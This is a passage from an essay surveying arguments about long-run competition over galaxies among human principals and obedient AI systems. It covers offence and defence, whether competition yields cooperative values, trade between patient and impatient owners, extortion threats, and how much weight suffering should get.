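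Sandberg assumes that nobody can gain by seizing claimed territory, because a defender could destroy the resources rather than surrender them, and the invader would have spent resources on the trip for nothing. Sandberg makes an exception for invaders with goals other than resources. The threat of destruction wouldn't deter an invader that only wanted its rivals gone, or that wanted the galaxy burned anyway.

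Defence might also be harder than it seems. The commenter conceded that the most efficient structures in space could be easy targets because they may be too large to dodge, so a defender would have to build something less efficient. Some attacks might also set off a chain reaction, such as the collapse of stars or vacuum decay, the collapse of empty space itself. If vacuum decay is possible, the destruction would spread at nearly the speed of light. The commenter thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that someone could cause it. If so, a group with very few resources could destroy everything within reach unless somebody policed every part of it.

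Shulman was less worried about attack, because settlers who couldn't hold a star system for long could still use up its resources quickly. But they might gain far less that way. Sandberg draws on earlier work arguing that most of the value of resources lies in using them in the very far future, and that using them too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. One reason to wait, which Shulman mentions, is that the same energy allows more computation at lower temperatures. Peaceful settlers who wanted to save their resources for trillions of years would need defences that lasted as long.

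The commenter put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and so estimated that leaving locust-like rivals unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. This assumes that such rivals take everything if attack is easier and almost nothing if defence is easier. The second assumption is reasonable if they start with 1% of the frontier, because the expected loss is then about 21%, close to the estimate. If they start with half, they keep half even if defence is easier, and the expected loss rises to 60%.

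When defence is easy, whoever reaches resources first can keep them, even a locust-like principal. If such a principal left Earth a century before everyone else, at a speed nobody could beat, its rivals might keep the solar system but could never take a galaxy from it.

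## What a world shaped by competition would contain

How bad it would be for an expansionist to take the galaxies depends on what it would do with them. It might fill them with happy people, miserable machines, or factories in which nobody feels anything. Even if every AI is obedient, machines would vastly outnumber their owners, so if machines can have experiences, most of what was good or bad about such a world would probably lie in the machines' lives.

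### Two kinds of agent

Bostrom warned in 2004 that art and play might stop helping agents compete. He contrasted eudaemonic agents (from the Greek for flourishing), which spend some of their resources on things they value for their own sake, with fitness-maximisers, which spend everything on surviving and multiplying.

Bostrom suggested one way in which music and jokes have helped people compete. Someone who has learned the violin, or who can make a room laugh, shows off health and intelligence in a way that is hard to fake. Future agents may have an easier way to prove such qualities. If they could let others inspect their software directly, they would gain nothing by showing off and might stop making music.

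He also described how consciousness could disappear. Suppose uploads buy specialised software to do jobs that their own minds used to do, much as firms hire accountants. An upload that uses such software for planning, memory and judging people works faster, but eventually little remains that resembles a whole mind. If only whole minds are conscious, the economy could go on growing after no one in it is conscious.

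Owners of obedient AI wouldn't have to change themselves to compete, because their machines can compete for them. But an owner who cares only about growth would choose the cheapest AI workers and would have no reason to find out whether they could feel anything.

### Cooperation as a winning strategy

Millidge doubts that owning capital would protect anyone's share, but he is more hopeful about values. In a December 2025 talk, he questioned whether competition among trillions of future AI systems would turn them all into identical machines whose only goal is to multiply.

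Millidge's first example is plankton, which already live under Malthusian conditions in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. Yet no super-plankton has replaced the rest. An organism has a limited energy budget, so it can't be best at everything, and each new species creates openings for others. When a species becomes very common, its rivals also gain more by specialising against it. This is good evidence that competition can produce variety, but as Millidge notes, plankton presumably don't have values.

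Human values came out of harsh competition. Millidge thinks affection helped our ancestors keep allies, play and curiosity taught them useful things, and anger and envy led them to punish cheats and resist anyone who became too powerful. Many animals show similar drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times. Human societies later built ideas such as duty and justice on these drives. He adds that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries because people with different beliefs could work together in them.

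People are bound to find this history encouraging, since they judge it by values that the same process gave them. The creatures in it also needed each other. Millidge himself expects competition to produce cooperative values only under certain conditions, and he thinks AI could change most of those conditions.

| Condition | Why it supports cooperative values | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
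| Roughly equal power | The weak can band together against the strong | Gaps in power may become huge |
| Gains from working together | Trading pays better than fighting | AIs with a single goal each may have little to trade |
| A risk of cheating | Agents need values such as honesty to keep cheats in check | AIs that read each other's minds may not need these values |
| Memory and repeated dealings | Cheats lose future business | AIs may remember more, for longer |
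| Good communication | Agents can negotiate | AIs may share thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | "Never steal" is easier to apply than a fresh calculation each time | AIs may calculate exactly when betrayal pays |

If all AI is obedient, these conditions have to hold among the principals. Suppose two firms each earn $3 million from every honest deal. A firm that cheats earns $5 million once, then $1 million a deal because nobody trusts it. If there is a 90% chance after each deal that another will follow, an honest firm can expect $30 million and a cheating firm $14 million. But if the cheating firm is so powerful that its victim has to keep dealing on the old terms, the cheating firm can expect $32 million.

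A principal can therefore grow so powerful that it no longer has its reasons to behave well. Millidge points out that an agent can be stronger than any other and still weaker than all the others together, so a coalition could still overpower it. But once a fast-growing group holds half of all resources, it is at least as rich as any coalition against it.

Several commenters on the talk objected that cooperating for gain isn't friendship. One had used the same kind of appointment calendar for five years, then dropped it on hearing of a better one. An agent that cooperates only for gain would drop its allies just as easily. Another commenter noted that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. Cooperation also needn't include the weak, and people's treatment of other animals suggests it might not. Someone who appears to be Millidge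 largely agreed in a reply, maintaining that competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, but accepting that future cooperation might exclude humans and might not resemble what people call good.

### Whether good things come with power

Carlsmith asks how much of what people value would survive if locust-like agents won. He worries more generally that two things that usually go together can stop doing so when somebody pushes very hard for only one of them. Sweetness, for example, was a fair guide to nourishing food until confectioners set out to make food as sweet as possible. Pushing very hard for power might likewise produce power without goodness.

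He expects the winners to keep learning and becoming more intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outwit rivals. Nobody knows whether every sophisticated mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious to some degree, but if so, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness.

Carlsmith is less hopeful that this world would contain pleasure, although pleasure may turn out to go with getting what one wants. Some people think beauty comes with good design, as in a gazelle, but he finds missiles not very beautiful and factories only passable. Agents may gain by being kind to their equals, but that gives them little reason to be kind to the weak. The world might at least be varied, because competitors would keep changing their strategies, but it would still have wars. He suggests people might feel about it roughly as they do about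 nature today, which some admire and others find horrifying.

Even goods that help agents gain power may be scarcer than they would be if someone wanted them for their own sake. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that a person who loves owning books will end up with far more of them than one who only wants to be well read. Similarly, an expansionist would pursue knowledge only as far as it helped with expansion.

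An audience member suggested to Carlsmith that a world shaped by competition might contain valuable things nobody has thought of yet. Carlsmith answered that any particular thing is unlikely to turn up by accident, unless something connects it to power. He thinks nobody should simply let unrestrained competition happen, because it could plausibly be terrible, though he doesn't claim to know that it would be.

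### What trade could rescue

Reflective principals who have lost most of their share might still get some of what they care about through trade. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of civilisation, while a smaller group wants as many happy lives as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly everything they want. The minority might get those galaxies even if it starts with very little, because the majority hardly values them.

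Differences in patience allow a similar bargain. A principal that discounts the future by 4% a year would value a galaxy it receives in 500 years at about two billionths of one it receives today. A principal with a discount rate of 0.1% would value it at about 61% of one it receives today. Patient principals could buy the distant future from impatient ones for very little, unless expansionists were bidding for it too.

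A minority could also pay expansionists to behave better. Suppose it would cost expansionists 0.5% of their income to give their machines pleasant lives. A reflective group with 1% of the world's income could cover this with about half its income. The expansionists would accept a payment slightly above the cost, because they could spend the difference on growth. But once the group's share fell below about 0.5%, it couldn't afford the payments even if it spent all its income. It would do better to buy a permanent promise early, if the expansionists' AI systems could make that promise binding.

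Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, expect ordinary markets to do much to keep early leads from becoming permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever reaches space resources first will keep them, but Goldstein and Salib reply that owners trade, so early holdings needn't determine later ones. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today. Hoarding a resource also gives others a reason to invent substitutes, and a democracy can break up a company that becomes too powerful.

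A galaxy may be harder to replace than oil, though, and a locust-like owner might refuse to sell. A buyer also needs money, not just a good use for the resource. Carlsmith notes that markets satisfy whoever can pay, so a machine that wanted staples and another that wanted paperclips could trade profitably in a world where nobody felt anything. Goldstein and Salib accept that wealth and welfare can diverge, and would correct this with taxes and transfers. They also warn that easily copied AI voters could break the democracy that would have to impose these policies.

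**Rivals who want everything.** Trade achieves much less when every group wants as many resources as possible for a different purpose. Suppose two equally rich groups want to fill the universe, one with bliss and the other with wisdom. If they could make minds that were almost perfectly blissful and almost perfectly wise, each would get nearly twice as much of what it wants as it would alone. Doubling is the most that two equal partners can gain, and there may be no way to combine their aims that well. Groups can also be too similar to trade. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer a conservationist.

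Wealth might make such rivals more common. People eventually have enough food and houses, so very rich owners would spend mostly on whatever they never tire of, which could be other people's happiness or shrines to themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what that wealth would earn at a 5% return.

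Reflective principals may not agree with each other either. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that two people who start from the same spot will still be close together if each walks ten metres, but may be far apart if each walks 100 miles. Moral reflection could separate people in the same way.

Many owners can gain far more than two if they share even a weak preference. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a million people own a galaxy each. They would all like to see flourishing civilisations, but each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much. Left alone, they all fill their galaxies with simulations. If they all agree to build civilisations instead, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, so

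gain = number of owners ÷ how many times more each values its private good = 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000

With only a few dozen owners, the same agreement would leave all of them worse off. The more competition concentrates ownership, the less this kind of trade can achieve. Each owner would also prefer to keep making simulations while the others built civilisations, so a government might have to tax everyone to pay for the civilisations. A locust-like principal, which doesn't value civilisations at all, would never join willingly.

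**Threats.** People can extort money from someone by threatening something that person cares about. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he pays her. Reflective principals could be especially vulnerable, because they may come to care about more things and be less willing to make threats themselves.

The harm from carrying out even a few threats could outweigh a great deal of good. Suppose the resources that could create one happy life could instead create suffering 100 times as bad as that life is good. If 1% of all resources went to carrying out threats, the suffering would outweigh all the good the other 99% could produce. A law against such threats would help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that rivals would agree to one or obey it.

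MacAskill once thought the future, if humanity survives, would on average be worth less than 1% of what it could be. After considering arguments about moral agreement and trade, he has raised his estimate to 5 to 10%.

### Facts and values

People could agree about everything a competitive world would contain and still disagree about how good it would be. Suppose expansionists take 99% of the galaxies, while reflective principals use the other 1% as well as anyone could. Suppose also that a universe in which everyone used every galaxy that well would be worth 100.

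| What the expansionists' galaxies contain | Value if suffering counts as much as happiness | Value if suffering counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that feel nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Lives a tenth as good as the best | About 11 | About 11 |
| Lives a tenth as bad as the best are good | About −9 | About −98 |

What the galaxies would contain depends on whether useful minds have to be conscious, whether suffering makes them work better, and whether owners with nothing to fear would still treat others well. These are mostly questions of fact, but how much weight to give suffering is a moral question that no discovery about machines would settle.

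The scores in the table are also based on the assumption that twice as many good lives are twice as good. On Ord's count, 1% of the galaxies within reach is still about 200 million. Someone who thinks that 200 million flourishing galaxies are nearly as good as 20 billion would give almost total displacement a score close to 100, provided the other galaxies contained only machines that feel nothing.

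Moral disagreement also explains part of the dispute over Millidge's talk. Suppose a society of machines kept promises and punished cheats for profit. Millidge and his critics could agree about how it worked and still disagree about its value. Someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter could be content with it, but the commenter with the appointment calendar would see nothing in it worth preserving for its own sake, because none of the machines would be anyone's friend.
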